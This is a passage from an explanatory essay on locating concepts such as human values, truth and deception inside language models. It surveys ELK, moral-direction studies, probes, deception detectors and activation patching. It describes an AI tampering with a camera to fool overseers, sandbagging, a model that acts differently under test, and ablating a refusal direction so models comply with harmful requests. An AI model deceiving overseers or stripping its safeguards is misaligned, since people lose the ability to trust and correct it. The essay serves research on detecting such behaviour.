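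The critic also suggests temporarily removing the concepts of what people say, since they may be easier to find than "true human values", and then seeing which remaining concept fits best. The critic doubts this would work. Researchers would need to find every such concept, and removing "what people call kind" could easily damage the network's concept of kindness too.

### The diamond and the camera

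The same problem arises for plain matters of fact. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show for each possible sequence of actions, then carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond.

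The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't predict the video correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a "reporter", a part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They first consider training it on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer. At least two reporters would do perfectly on these:

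- The direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. For example, the predictor might record what is at every point in space, while people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The translator finds the diamond's position and reports which description applies.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the predicted video and the actions, and reports that.

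People's beliefs are correct in the easy cases, so the direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers. If people occasionally make mistakes, the labels favour the human simulator, because it copies the mistakes. But even perfect labels don't favour the direct translator. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* makes the same point about language models: training on error-free answers doesn't favour "tell the truth" over "tell what the questioner thinks is true".

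When tampering fools people, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there. A search for plans that get this answer from the human simulator would count such tampering as a success. The two reporters closely match "good for people" and "looks good to people", respectively.

An obvious remedy is to collect cases where an observer would be fooled but someone else knows the truth. Christiano and colleagues consider having a person operate the vault, try to fool the observers and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, but an observer thinks to check only numbers 12, 17 and 90, and so finds nothing wrong. The operator's labels rule out a reporter that simulates this observer.

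But the labels don't rule out a reporter that simulates a person who checks all 100 weaknesses. That reporter would pass every test the operator could devise, and would still fail if an advanced AI exploited a fact about transistors that no person knows. AI assistants could teach people more about transistors, but the better labels that resulted would rule out only this human simulator and leave a better-informed one. People might also never catch up with the predictor, because it may take far more computation to train an AI that can explain its knowledge than one that can use it.

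Christiano and colleagues are looking for a method that works in the worst case. They say it isn't obvious which reporter training would produce, and they don't claim it would be the human simulator.

Without better labels, developers could try to favour the direct translator through some other property of its answers. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding answers that vary with the predictor's internal state, since a basic human simulator's answers depend only on the video and the actions. But a reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds that fit what a person would see, then answer as if that world were real. Its answers would vary as much as the reward requires without being any more truthful.

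### Cases that separate two rivals

Suppose a researcher uses labelled medical advice to choose between two concepts in a network: "the advice helps the patient" and "the patient likes the advice". The two concepts agree on all 10,000 of her labels, because patients liked all the helpful advice and none of the unhelpful advice. Each label is therefore equally probable under either concept, so if she thought the two equally likely at the start, she should still think so after seeing all the labels.

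Now she adds a few cases where the concepts disagree, such as correct advice to stop drinking that the patient resents. If 10 per cent of labels are random errors, each of these labels multiplies the odds of the concept it matches by 9. Three that match "helps" give odds of 729 to 1 in its favour, and a fourth that matches "likes" reduces them to 81 to 1. A few such cases can therefore distinguish the concepts when 10,000 others could not. This requires the errors to be independent, because three raters who share a misconception provide little more evidence than one.

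If patients supply the labels by rating the advice they received, all three cases may favour "likes", which would give odds of 729 to 1 for the wrong concept.

A yes-or-no case can at best halve a list of candidates, so three well-chosen cases with correct labels could pick one concept out of eight. But researchers can't design a case to exclude a rival they haven't thought of, and random testing can catch such a rival only if the rival is wrong often enough. If a located concept agrees with correct labels on 10,000 random cases, researchers can be 95 per cent confident that it is wrong on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 ordinary plans. Under the ε/q bound, this error rate gives no guarantee once a search applies more than 11.7 bits of selection.

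In other cases the network itself doesn't distinguish between the rival concepts. This is Jozdien's pointer resolution problem, which the altruist had with animal souls. If nearly every patient in the network's training data who agrees to a treatment also wants it, the network may have a single concept for agreeing and wanting. Researchers could locate that concept exactly, and the target would still be ambiguous for a patient who agrees under pressure. Jozdien adds that the researchers couldn't fix this with a precise specification of their own, because retargeting doesn't refine the network's concepts.

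### Who could label the deciding cases?

Someone can check whether the diamond is still in the vault by opening it and looking. Christiano and colleagues deliberately restrict themselves to questions like this, which have an unambiguous true answer. There is no comparable check for human values, and people tend to disagree about the cases that would distinguish them from similar concepts.

Asking people what they value may give wrong answers, because according to *Human Values ≠ Goodness* they have no easy access to their own values and sometimes believe they value something a lot before realising that they value it only a little. A commenter on the essay also disputes what should count as a value. The commenter holds "help sick friends" as a considered value but feels mostly annoyance at the thought of buying and delivering groceries for one. Wentworth's test of yearning would give this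 errand a low score, while a test of considered principles would give it a high one. The case is therefore very good for distinguishing the two concepts, but no one can label it without first choosing between them.

Another commenter raises the case of a sadist who enjoys torturing animals and whose whole society has taught him that it is wrong. Wentworth replies that the sadist has practical reasons not to do it, since other people care a lot about animals and he probably wants to keep those people as friends. But he accepts that if basically all humans enjoyed torturing animals, then by their own values they should do it. The commenter finds this far too confident. He thinks both yearnings and social teaching are possible sources of his "real values", and that he would need to do or learn much more philosophy to find out what those are.

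People may use the same word for different values, so asking more people doesn't remove the difficulty. *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, a talk published by FAR AI, describes three people who all value honesty. The first checks whether they can fully endorse what they are saying, the second whether listeners might take the words to mean something stronger, and the third whether rigorous methods support the claim. The second person would object to a true statement that is likely to mislead its audience, while the other two might call it honest. Averaging their labels could therefore produce a concept that none of them holds.

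The labels could instead aim at what an ideal philosopher would conclude after long reflection, but the reviewer who worried about YouTube videos says he wouldn't recognise that concept even if he saw ten examples of it. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad call "human values" a flexible expression whose meaning people often leave at an intuitive level. They also think it far from obvious that AIs should follow human preferences, given that some humans are sociopaths and sadists.

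This is a reason to prefer a target such as "what the user intends", as Wentworth does. Users can often say afterwards whether a result was what they meant, which makes some of the deciding cases much easier to label. But their answers depend on what they have noticed. The homeowner who hasn't noticed the dangerous wiring would say the kitchen was exactly what she had asked for.

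## What have researchers found when they looked for values inside language models?

Language models contain directions that track people's moral judgements, and steering along them changes how models answer moral questions. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites 2022 work by Patrick Schramowski and colleagues, who found that language models arrange right and wrong much as people do. More recent studies have tested what else these directions respond to, with mixed results.

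### Good deeds and good grammar

People call a deed, a sentence or a watch "good" and mean something different each time. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether language models keep moral, grammatical and economic value separate. They wrote 17 sentences about actions that ranged from very immoral to very moral, then made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" became, in its worst version, "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes." Because every action appears at every level of grammar, morality and grammar vary independently across the 68 sentences. For a second set of 68, they added an irrelevant object at four price levels. For example, the kidney donor notices a nurse's watch, which might be a $25 Casio or a $7,500 Omega.

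One group of native English speakers rated the first set for morality and another rated it for grammar, both from −10 to 10. The morality group gave the kidney donor about 9 in both the grammatically correct version and the least grammatical one. Across the 68 sentences, the morality and grammar ratings had a correlation of only 0.05.

Several models did much worse. In Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, the model's own ratings of morality and grammar correlated at 0.46, and in Google's Gemma 3 27B they correlated at 0.40. Qwen2.5 7B rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77, although the sentence has no errors. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages, although the version the paper quotes has a small error.

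The contamination mostly ran one way. In every chat model except one, morality ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher, and they barely changed with grammar or price. Grammar and price ratings, by contrast, often rose and fell with morality:

| Model | Grammar ratings: correlation with human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings: correlation with human morality ratings | Price ratings: correlation with real prices | Price ratings: correlation with the model's morality ratings |
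|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.92 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

Suppose someone used Qwen2.5 7B's price ratings to search for texts that mention expensive objects, and kept the top 1 per cent. If the ratings are roughly Gaussian, the chosen texts would be about 0.8 standard deviations above average in price and 1.9 above average in morality. The search would mostly be finding good deeds. (Some of this may come from the wording of the question. The prompt asked for "the value of the purchasable good", which a small model might take partly as a question about goodness.)

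GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and the open GPT-OSS models showed almost none of the effect. Size doesn't seem to explain the difference, because Qwen2.5 72B confused morality with grammar nearly as much as the 7B version, and parameter count had almost no correlation with the effect across models. Models from the same family tended to behave alike. The overlap was also present in the activations of base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no chat training, so RLHF isn't needed to produce it. Cho and colleagues suspect that it comes from language, because people use words like "good" for all these kinds of value.

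They also tested whether a model might rate immoral acts and ungrammatical sentences low simply because both are rare in text. When they matched sentences with more and fewer errors for the probability Qwen2.5 7B assigned them, the model's ratings of morality and grammar still correlated at 0.40.

### Directions that passed their validation

Cho and colleagues also looked for the three kinds of value in the activations of open models, using the same subtraction as in the toy tree example. For morality, they contrasted 48 sentences about very good actions, such as smuggling clean water into a war-torn city, with 48 about very bad ones, such as setting off a nuclear device to cause a tsunami. For grammar, they contrasted correct and incorrect sentences, and for price, expensive and cheap objects, such as a Fabergé egg and a plastic Easter egg.

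They then validated each direction on new data, fairly thoroughly by the standards of the field. Scores on the morality direction correlated with people's ratings of 464 moral scenarios from earlier studies. The grammar direction separated new correct sentences from incorrect ones. Scores on the price direction correlated with the retail prices of new objects, at 0.77 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.49 in Mistral Small 24B. None of the directions correlated significantly with the sizes of animals, the temperatures of US states or the wetness of weather.

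But on the 68 sentences, Qwen2.5 7B's scores on the morality and grammar directions correlated at 0.75 in the layer with the most overlap. Morality explained more of the variation in the grammar scores than the grammatical errors did. The validation couldn't have revealed this, because morality never varies in grammar examples like "I go to the store everyday" and "I goes to the store everyday", and the size of an animal isn't a kind of value. The problem appeared only when the researchers varied the concept and a specific rival concept independently.

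Two concepts can be separate in a model's ratings but still mixed in its internal directions. Qwen3 32B's grammar ratings were almost unaffected by morality, but scores on its grammar direction still depended on morality in the layer that the researchers examined. They couldn't check the directions in closed models such as GPT-5.4, whose activations are not public.

In the layer of greatest overlap, Qwen2.5 7B's morality scores did not depend significantly on grammar. They did in several other layers, so the asymmetry is less consistent inside the model than in its ratings. The correlation between morality and price even changed sign, from 0.37 in an early layer to −0.80 in a middle one. A search for expensive things could therefore favour good deeds or bad ones, depending on which layer researchers used to locate the concept of price.

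Cho and colleagues partly repaired the confusion with a form of ablation. Removing the morality direction once had no reliable effect, even on moral ratings, so they subtracted it twice, which reverses an activation along that direction. For the oak sentence in the toy example, this would turn a tree score of 14 into −14. In the layer where this worked best, it raised the correlation between Qwen2.5 7B's price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55. Reversing the direction in middle layers also brought the model's grammar ratings closer to people's, while its ratings of animal size and other control quantities did not change.

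This is good evidence that moral information was interfering with the other judgements, but weaker evidence that the researchers had found the model's whole concept of morality. Reversing the direction reduced the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. If the ratings had depended on that direction alone, the correlation should have turned negative, so they presumably also depended on other moral information in the model.

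### A "value" direction that measures confidence

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for value in the reinforcement learning sense, which is the reward an agent can expect from its current situation onward. A chess program, for example, should assign a high value to a position that it will probably win. They wanted to know whether Qwen3-8B, another small Alibaba model, has a direction that tracks how likely its current approach is to succeed.

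The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives only +1 or −1 as feedback. Once the player works out the rule, the researchers take the next paragraph and compare activations on the words before and after the point where it satisfies the rule. In their example, the player adds a dash and the words "and I absolutely loved it" to a sentence about eating a sandwich. The researchers treat activations on the added words as high value and those on the earlier words as low value, then average the difference over all the conversations to get the direction.

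The direction separated later words from earlier ones with an AUROC above 0.95 on 25 rules that the researchers had not used to build it. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen example of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen example of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This result is less convincing because the high-value words always came later in the paragraph, so success at the task varied with position in the text, as morality would have varied with grammar without careful design.

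Tests on other tasks are more persuasive. When the researchers asked the model whether its answer to a competition mathematics problem was correct, the direction scored higher on "yes" than on "no". When they asked whether the answer was incorrect, the pattern reversed, so the direction was not simply tracking the word "yes". The score also dropped just before the model changed course with a word such as "Wait". Steering toward high value made the model backtrack less and express more confidence in its answers. Steering the other way made it second-guess itself and fill any code it wrote with rambling comments.

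Jiang and colleagues then trained 50 copies of the model to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit", over other options. Before training, the target word scored highest on the direction in 21 per cent of trials, which is about chance. After training, it did so in 36 per cent. This increase does not by itself show that the direction measures desires in the model, or that training created a desire for grapefruit.

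But the score rose only when the word appeared in the model's own answer, not when it appeared in the user's list of options. Steering an option's score upward in that list didn't make the model choose it more often. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the direction reflects the model's confidence in what it is doing rather than how desirable the word is. This confidence carried over to unrelated work. When asked to use their preferred word in variable names, the models wrote shorter code with fewer comments.

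A direction that researchers could reasonably call "value" can therefore have little to do with what people value. Among 55,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots, those that scored highest tended to ask for facts from a passage in a fixed format. The lowest-scoring prompts included "is Taiwan China?" and a request for a synopsis of *Swan Lake*. A search for prompts that maximised this score would probably produce many requests for routine data entry.

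Researchers could end up optimising for an assistant's confidence by accident. Suppose they looked for "what the user intends" by contrasting the assistant's successful answers with its failures. In ordinary use, a confident assistant is usually doing what the user wanted, so a direction that represents confidence would fit most of their examples. It would not match the user's intentions when the assistant was confidently doing the wrong task.

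In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues built the same kind of direction in a larger model that other researchers had trained to behave differently when it recognises a test. Prompts the model had learned to treat as tests scored higher than ordinary ones. The paper suggests that the model may associate tests with reward, or that tests may simply have clearer criteria for success. In either case, a search for plans that score highly on this direction might favour ones that resemble tests.

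Most of these results come from a single model with 8 billion parameters, and *The Value Axis* warns that the direction may contain quirks of the guessing game used to find it. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Andy Han, David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov, who found a similar direction by training models with reinforcement learning and called it a "functional welfare axis". Because two groups found similar directions by different methods, a pure artefact is less likely. But one group named its direction after value and the other after welfare, so the names are a poor guide to what these directions measure.

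### Five kinds of moral concern

The most positive results come from Yu and colleagues. They used moral foundations theory, which holds that people's moral judgements draw on five distinct concerns, namely care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A rival theory holds that all moral judgements are based on perceived harm. The researchers studied 14 models from four families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, in versions from before and after chat training. For each concern they used about 200 one-sentence scenarios. Another language model wrote most of these, and people checked them. The researchers built the direction for care by contrasting the care scenarios with ones about breaches of social convention, and built the other four directions in the same way.

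To compare the directions with human judgement, the researchers scored Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. In all seven base models, posts about each of the five concerns scored higher on the matching direction than posts with no moral content. This supports part of Wentworth's picture, since the models learned these distinctions just by learning to predict text.

The separation was modest, however. In Qwen2.5-7B, the base model that did best, a post about a given concern outscored a non-moral post about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For loyalty, the typical figure across the base models was 56 per cent. These figures somewhat overstate the separation, because the researchers took them from whichever layer separated the posts best. In other layers, the directions sometimes pointed the wrong way. Averaged over the five concerns, this happened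 in a third of the layers of Llama 3.1 8B before chat training and in only 4 per cent afterwards. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, chat training weakened the separation for all five concerns.

Steering worked better. The researchers steered along each direction while the models filled in a standard questionnaire about moral concerns. For 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, they found at least one layer where the relevant answers rose and fell almost in proportion to the strength of the steering. Steering lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models tested. It also changed the answers to a different questionnaire about values and a question about political views, which makes it less likely that steering had only changed how the models filled in one form.

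They also steered the models with dictionary features, combining the ten closest to the direction for each concern. In 17 of 20 comparisons, this moved the answers more than the direction itself did. The difference was especially clear for loyalty and authority in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, where the original directions had little effect. They suggest that chat training had partly buried these concerns in the representation of social convention.

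Yu and colleagues describe the five concerns as distinct directions inside the models and take this as support for the theory that morality has several dimensions, but their own comparisons show a less clear separation. Loyalty and authority almost coincided in all 14 models, with the two groups of posts between 0.06 and 0.27 standard deviations apart. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14, although the theory groups it with care. Only care and sanctity stood apart in nearly all the models.

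This would be a problem for anyone building a target from parts, as Wentworth expects to do. If the target included loyalty to the user, and the model's direction for loyalty were nearly the same as its direction for authority, the search might look for plans in which the AI obeys whoever is in charge. An employee who reports her manager's fraud to the company's owners is loyal to the owners but defies the manager's authority, and a shared direction would represent her case poorly.

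Using one of these directions as a target has a more basic problem. The direction for care separates texts that involve care or harm from texts that involve neither, so it identifies a topic but does not distinguish better conduct from worse. In Llama 3.1 8B, the dictionary features closest to it include one that responds to descriptions of physical suffering, so a search that maximised the care score might return vivid accounts of people in pain. The morality direction in *Value Entanglement* doesn't have this flaw, because Cho and colleagues built it by subtracting bad actions from good ones.

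### Easy cases and human ratings

Both studies of morality used short texts. The scenarios in the moral foundations study averaged 12 to 15 words, and the sentences in *Value Entanglement* were about as long or slightly longer. A sentence about donating a kidney, for example, states the action and its purpose. A search for plans would have to score long sequences of steps whose consequences nobody has written down, and neither study shows that the directions work on such sequences.

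The moral cases were also conventional. Almost everyone approves of pulling a child from a burning building and disapproves of selling counterfeit cancer drugs. Chat models as different as GPT-3.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 matched people's moral ratings almost perfectly on these sentences, so the test can barely distinguish between models, and is even less able to distinguish between similar concepts inside one model. Yu and colleagues kept only Reddit posts with a single label and high-confidence annotations. This is a sensible way to find a direction, but it removes many of the contested cases where rival concepts would lead to different judgements.

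Both studies also used people's ratings or labels as the truth. A direction for "what a survey respondent would call virtuous" would have passed every test that Cho and colleagues gave their morality direction. It would match the ratings of the 464 scenarios and would not vary with animal sizes or grammatical errors. The steering results don't rule it out either, because a questionnaire records which moral statements a model endorses, and a model could base its answers on a concept of what people endorse.

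Yu and colleagues cite two earlier studies of models' behaviour that give some reason to take this possibility seriously. Gabriel Simmons (2022) found that language models tailor their moral justifications to the political identity suggested in the prompt. José Luiz Nunes and colleagues (2024) found gaps between the abstract principles that models endorse and their judgements of concrete cases. A model that behaves like this must represent what different people would say about a moral question.

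Researchers could test for this by adapting the design of *Value Entanglement*, keeping an action fixed and varying how much praise it receives, as Cho and colleagues varied grammar and price. The kidney donor might stay anonymous in one version and appear on television in another, and a man who cheats his business partner might go unnoticed or win an award for his success. If scores on the morality direction rose with the praise, the direction would partly be measuring praise. None of these three studies ran such a test. The alternatives they examined most carefully, grammar and price, are among the easiest to tell apart from morality.

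## What do probes and interventions show about a located concept?

To go beyond the studies of moral directions, researchers would have to show that they can read a concept from a model's activations, that the model uses that information, and that it uses it as the intended concept rather than a rival concept. Each is harder to show than the one before. Much of the published evidence concerns the first, which requires only labelled examples and a small classifier.

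### Reading a concept with a probe

A linear probe converts an activation h into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

w is a direction, b sets the cut-off, and σ maps any score to a number between 0 and 1. For the toy tree direction (3, 0, −1), the cut-off of 5 gives b = −5. The oak sentence scored 14, so its probability of being about trees is σ(14 − 5) = σ(9), or 99.99 per cent. The car sentence scored 3, so its probability is σ(3 − 5) = σ(−2), or 12 per cent. Researchers often find w and b by training, which adjusts them to make the correct labels as probable as possible.

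If the sentences about trees are all set outdoors, the direction found from them can represent the outdoors rather than trees. High accuracy on more sentences of the same kind will not reveal the mistake.

A probe can also do well by learning the task itself, relying little on what the network represents. If each example's activations consist of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can fit any labels on 4,097 examples, unless the activations all lie in a single hyperplane. Testing on new examples usually exposes this. But words recur, so a probe that has memorised one label per word will also do well on new sentences.

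Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure whether a probe reads information from a network or memorises the labels itself. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from an early language model called ELMo. They also trained probes on a control task, which gives each distinct word a random part of speech that stays the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be labelled an adverb. ELMo couldn't have learned these random labels in training, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

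A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control, a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network learned the control's meaningless labels nearly as well. When Hewitt and Liang cut it to ten hidden units, it kept its accuracy and its selectivity rose to 16.6 points. Selectivity can also change which layer of a network looks most informative. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but less selective.

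Control tasks have their own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they reward pure memorisation because they fix one label per word, whereas real parts of speech depend on context, as when "love" is a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a different probing method, which scored 74 per cent on a control task. That score would have made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had ranked it as the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe.

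For retargeting, the more serious limitation is that random labels can't show whether a probe has learned a correlated cue instead of the concept. A tree probe that actually detects the outdoors would still have excellent selectivity, because the activations do represent the outdoors. To catch this, researchers need a control for that particular cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes such a control. Its probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would rescue a failed answer if copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early an activation comes. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels they had shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average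 AUROC of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other. This rules out position as the whole explanation, but researchers can only build such a control for a cue they already suspect.

### Looking for truth and finding Alice's opinion

Labels come from people, so a probe trained on them may learn what people believe, like the human simulator in the vault with the diamond. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) tried to do without labels. Its method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe assigns them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. If it tracks truth, the two should add up to 1 and one of them should be near 0. Training therefore looks for the probe that minimises

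(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²,

added up over all the questions. The hope was that few things in a network other than truth would be this consistent.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the formula doesn't single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms would then be exactly zero, so this probe would score as well as a perfect truth detector. The proof doesn't show whether training would find such a probe, so they also ran experiments.

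Researchers gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Unsupervised methods recovered the reviews' sentiment well without these words, but their accuracy fell to chance when the words were added. Two simpler methods sorted the reviews by the added word instead, as did contrast-consistent search in many of its 50 runs, which differed only in their random starting points.

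In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and gave her opinion of the review, again chosen at random. The methods recovered Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment, which was still visible in the activations as a smaller division within each group. The methods had picked out whatever was most prominent, and people's opinions are likely to be prominent in a model trained on human writing.

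Newer methods have the same weakness. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how well a range of methods could pick the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. Adding to the prompt that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. On politicians' statements and similar claims, nearly all the methods tracked political leaning better than factual accuracy, even when the prompt was about accuracy. These included a probe trained with correct labels on an easier task, so a few trustworthy labels don't necessarily solve the problem.

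Canavan and colleagues also mixed the mathematics problems with political opinions, which have no agreed answer. A sensible truth score for the opinions would be near the middle, but the methods scored them about as confidently as the mathematics. A probe for good and bad conduct might likewise give contested moral questions a firm score when there is nothing definite to detect.

### Detectors that learn one kind of lie

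Deception is a useful comparison for values because it is also abstract and takes many forms. If a probe has found deception in general, it should work on a kind of lie that was missing from its training data.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural-network probes on four open models that had sometimes been prompted to deceive. With the most data and the fullest access to activations, the average AUROC was 0.99 on new examples of the same kind of lie. It was 0.67 on other kinds, such as a model's false denial that it knows something a malicious user wants. More training data usually improved AUROC on the same kind of lie and slightly lowered it on other kinds. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to detect traces of the instruction to lie.

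A probe may miss information that is present in the activations. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a linear probe using examples of a model's deception in role-play. It reached AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.71 on two sets of answers about insider trading, and 0.61 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. They then identified the 100 directions along which the training examples' activations varied most. Probes trained on the same examples, but using only 8 to 15 of these directions, reached 0.93 on the harder insider-trading set and 0.83 on sandbagging.

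So something more general was available, but training on role-play alone had not selected it. Yoo and Skapars needed labelled examples of the new lies to find the right directions. When a language model chose directions from their descriptions, without those labels, the results were 0.88 for insider trading and only 0.66 for sandbagging. For human values, people dispute the labels that would select the right directions.

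Good results on new data can also mislead. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on a small model's lies about geography, and the probe then perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But all the lies followed the same template, and the paper notes that the probe may have learned the template.

Kumar (2026) is more optimistic in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*. He found that probes for Google's Gemma 3 models failed on unfamiliar writing styles mainly because their training data was too narrow. After training on varied styles, the probes averaged about 0.98 on styles they had not seen. But a new style is a smaller change than a new kind of lie. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained whole language models as detectors on half of their lie types. The detectors reached 0.95 on those types but only 0.70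 to 0.75 on the rest, and combining more datasets didn't help. They did better on new lies that superficially resembled the old ones.

Even the labels marking which answers are lies are uncertain. About a quarter of them changed when Hopkins and colleagues had a stronger model recheck them. Cooney, Africa and Irving argue in *Did you lie?* that many earlier results are hard to interpret because nobody had verified that the model believed the opposite of what it said. They trained 13 models with verified hidden beliefs. Every detector that read activations did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie.

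### Testing whether the model uses what a probe reads

A probe can read a concept from a network's activations even if nothing later in the network depends on it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) stresses that decodability does not imply use, and cites *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar and colleagues, 2021). That study removed the information a probe was reading and measured how much worse the model then performed. It found that how well a probe could read a property did not predict how much removing it hurt performance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still warns researchers to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information in a network.

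Ablation tests whether a behaviour depends on a direction. If the model loses that behaviour but keeps its other abilities, the direction was necessary for the behaviour in those cases. A control helps here too, since removing a random direction of the same size should have little effect. If ablation changes nothing, the direction may be unimportant, or the network may have a backup. Sen Sharma and colleagues found a backup when they blocked a job's description from reaching the 122 attention heads that carry it.

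Steering adds a direction to a network's activations to test whether the direction is sufficient to produce a behaviour. If the behaviour then appears in cases where it otherwise would not, the direction is sufficient, given everything else the network is doing. However, adding a large multiple of the direction can take an activation far outside the range the network normally produces, and later layers may then respond in ways they never would in ordinary use.

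The best-known direction to pass both tests concerns refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a direction in each of 13 open chat models by subtracting average activations on harmless instructions from those on harmful ones. Removing the direction made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This is unusually strong evidence that the models use the direction, but it doesn't settle whether the direction represents "this request is harmful" or "refuse this request", because a direction representing either one would produce both results.

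Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, describe it as a test of whether the copied activation changes the model's output. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". A researcher would:

1. Run the Eiffel Tower sentence and save the activation at one layer and one word.
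2. Start the Colosseum sentence, and replace its activation at the same place with the saved one.
3. Let the rest of the network run, and see which city it names.

If the model now answers "Paris", the copied activation was sufficient to carry the landmark's location into that run. She can also copy an activation from the Colosseum sentence into the Eiffel Tower sentence. If the model then stops answering "Paris", the original activation was necessary for that answer. If the answer doesn't change, the result is again harder to interpret, because other words or layers may carry the same information.

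The values copied in this way come from the network itself, so patching avoids the arbitrary size of a steering push. But a whole activation contains a great deal besides the landmark, such as its style of architecture and the language of the sentence. To test one direction v, scaled to length 1, researchers copy only how far the activation extends along it:

new activation = h_B + ((h_A − h_B) · v) v,

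where h_A comes from the saved run and h_B from the run they are changing. This ought to give a precise test of whether v is the direction the model uses. Unfortunately, it can give a perfect result for a direction the model doesn't use.

### A pathway that is normally inactive

A toy network takes a number x and computes three hidden numbers from it, (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second hidden number plus the third, which equals x. The first has no effect on the output. Changing the second would change the output, but it is always 0, so the network transmits x entirely through the third.

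Now suppose a researcher patches along the direction (1, 1, 0), which leaves out the third hidden number. The hidden numbers are (5, 0, 5) when x is 5 and (1, 0, 1) when x is 1, so the sum of the first two differs by 4. Patching the run with x = 1 adds half of this difference to each of those two numbers, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be if the direction carried x.

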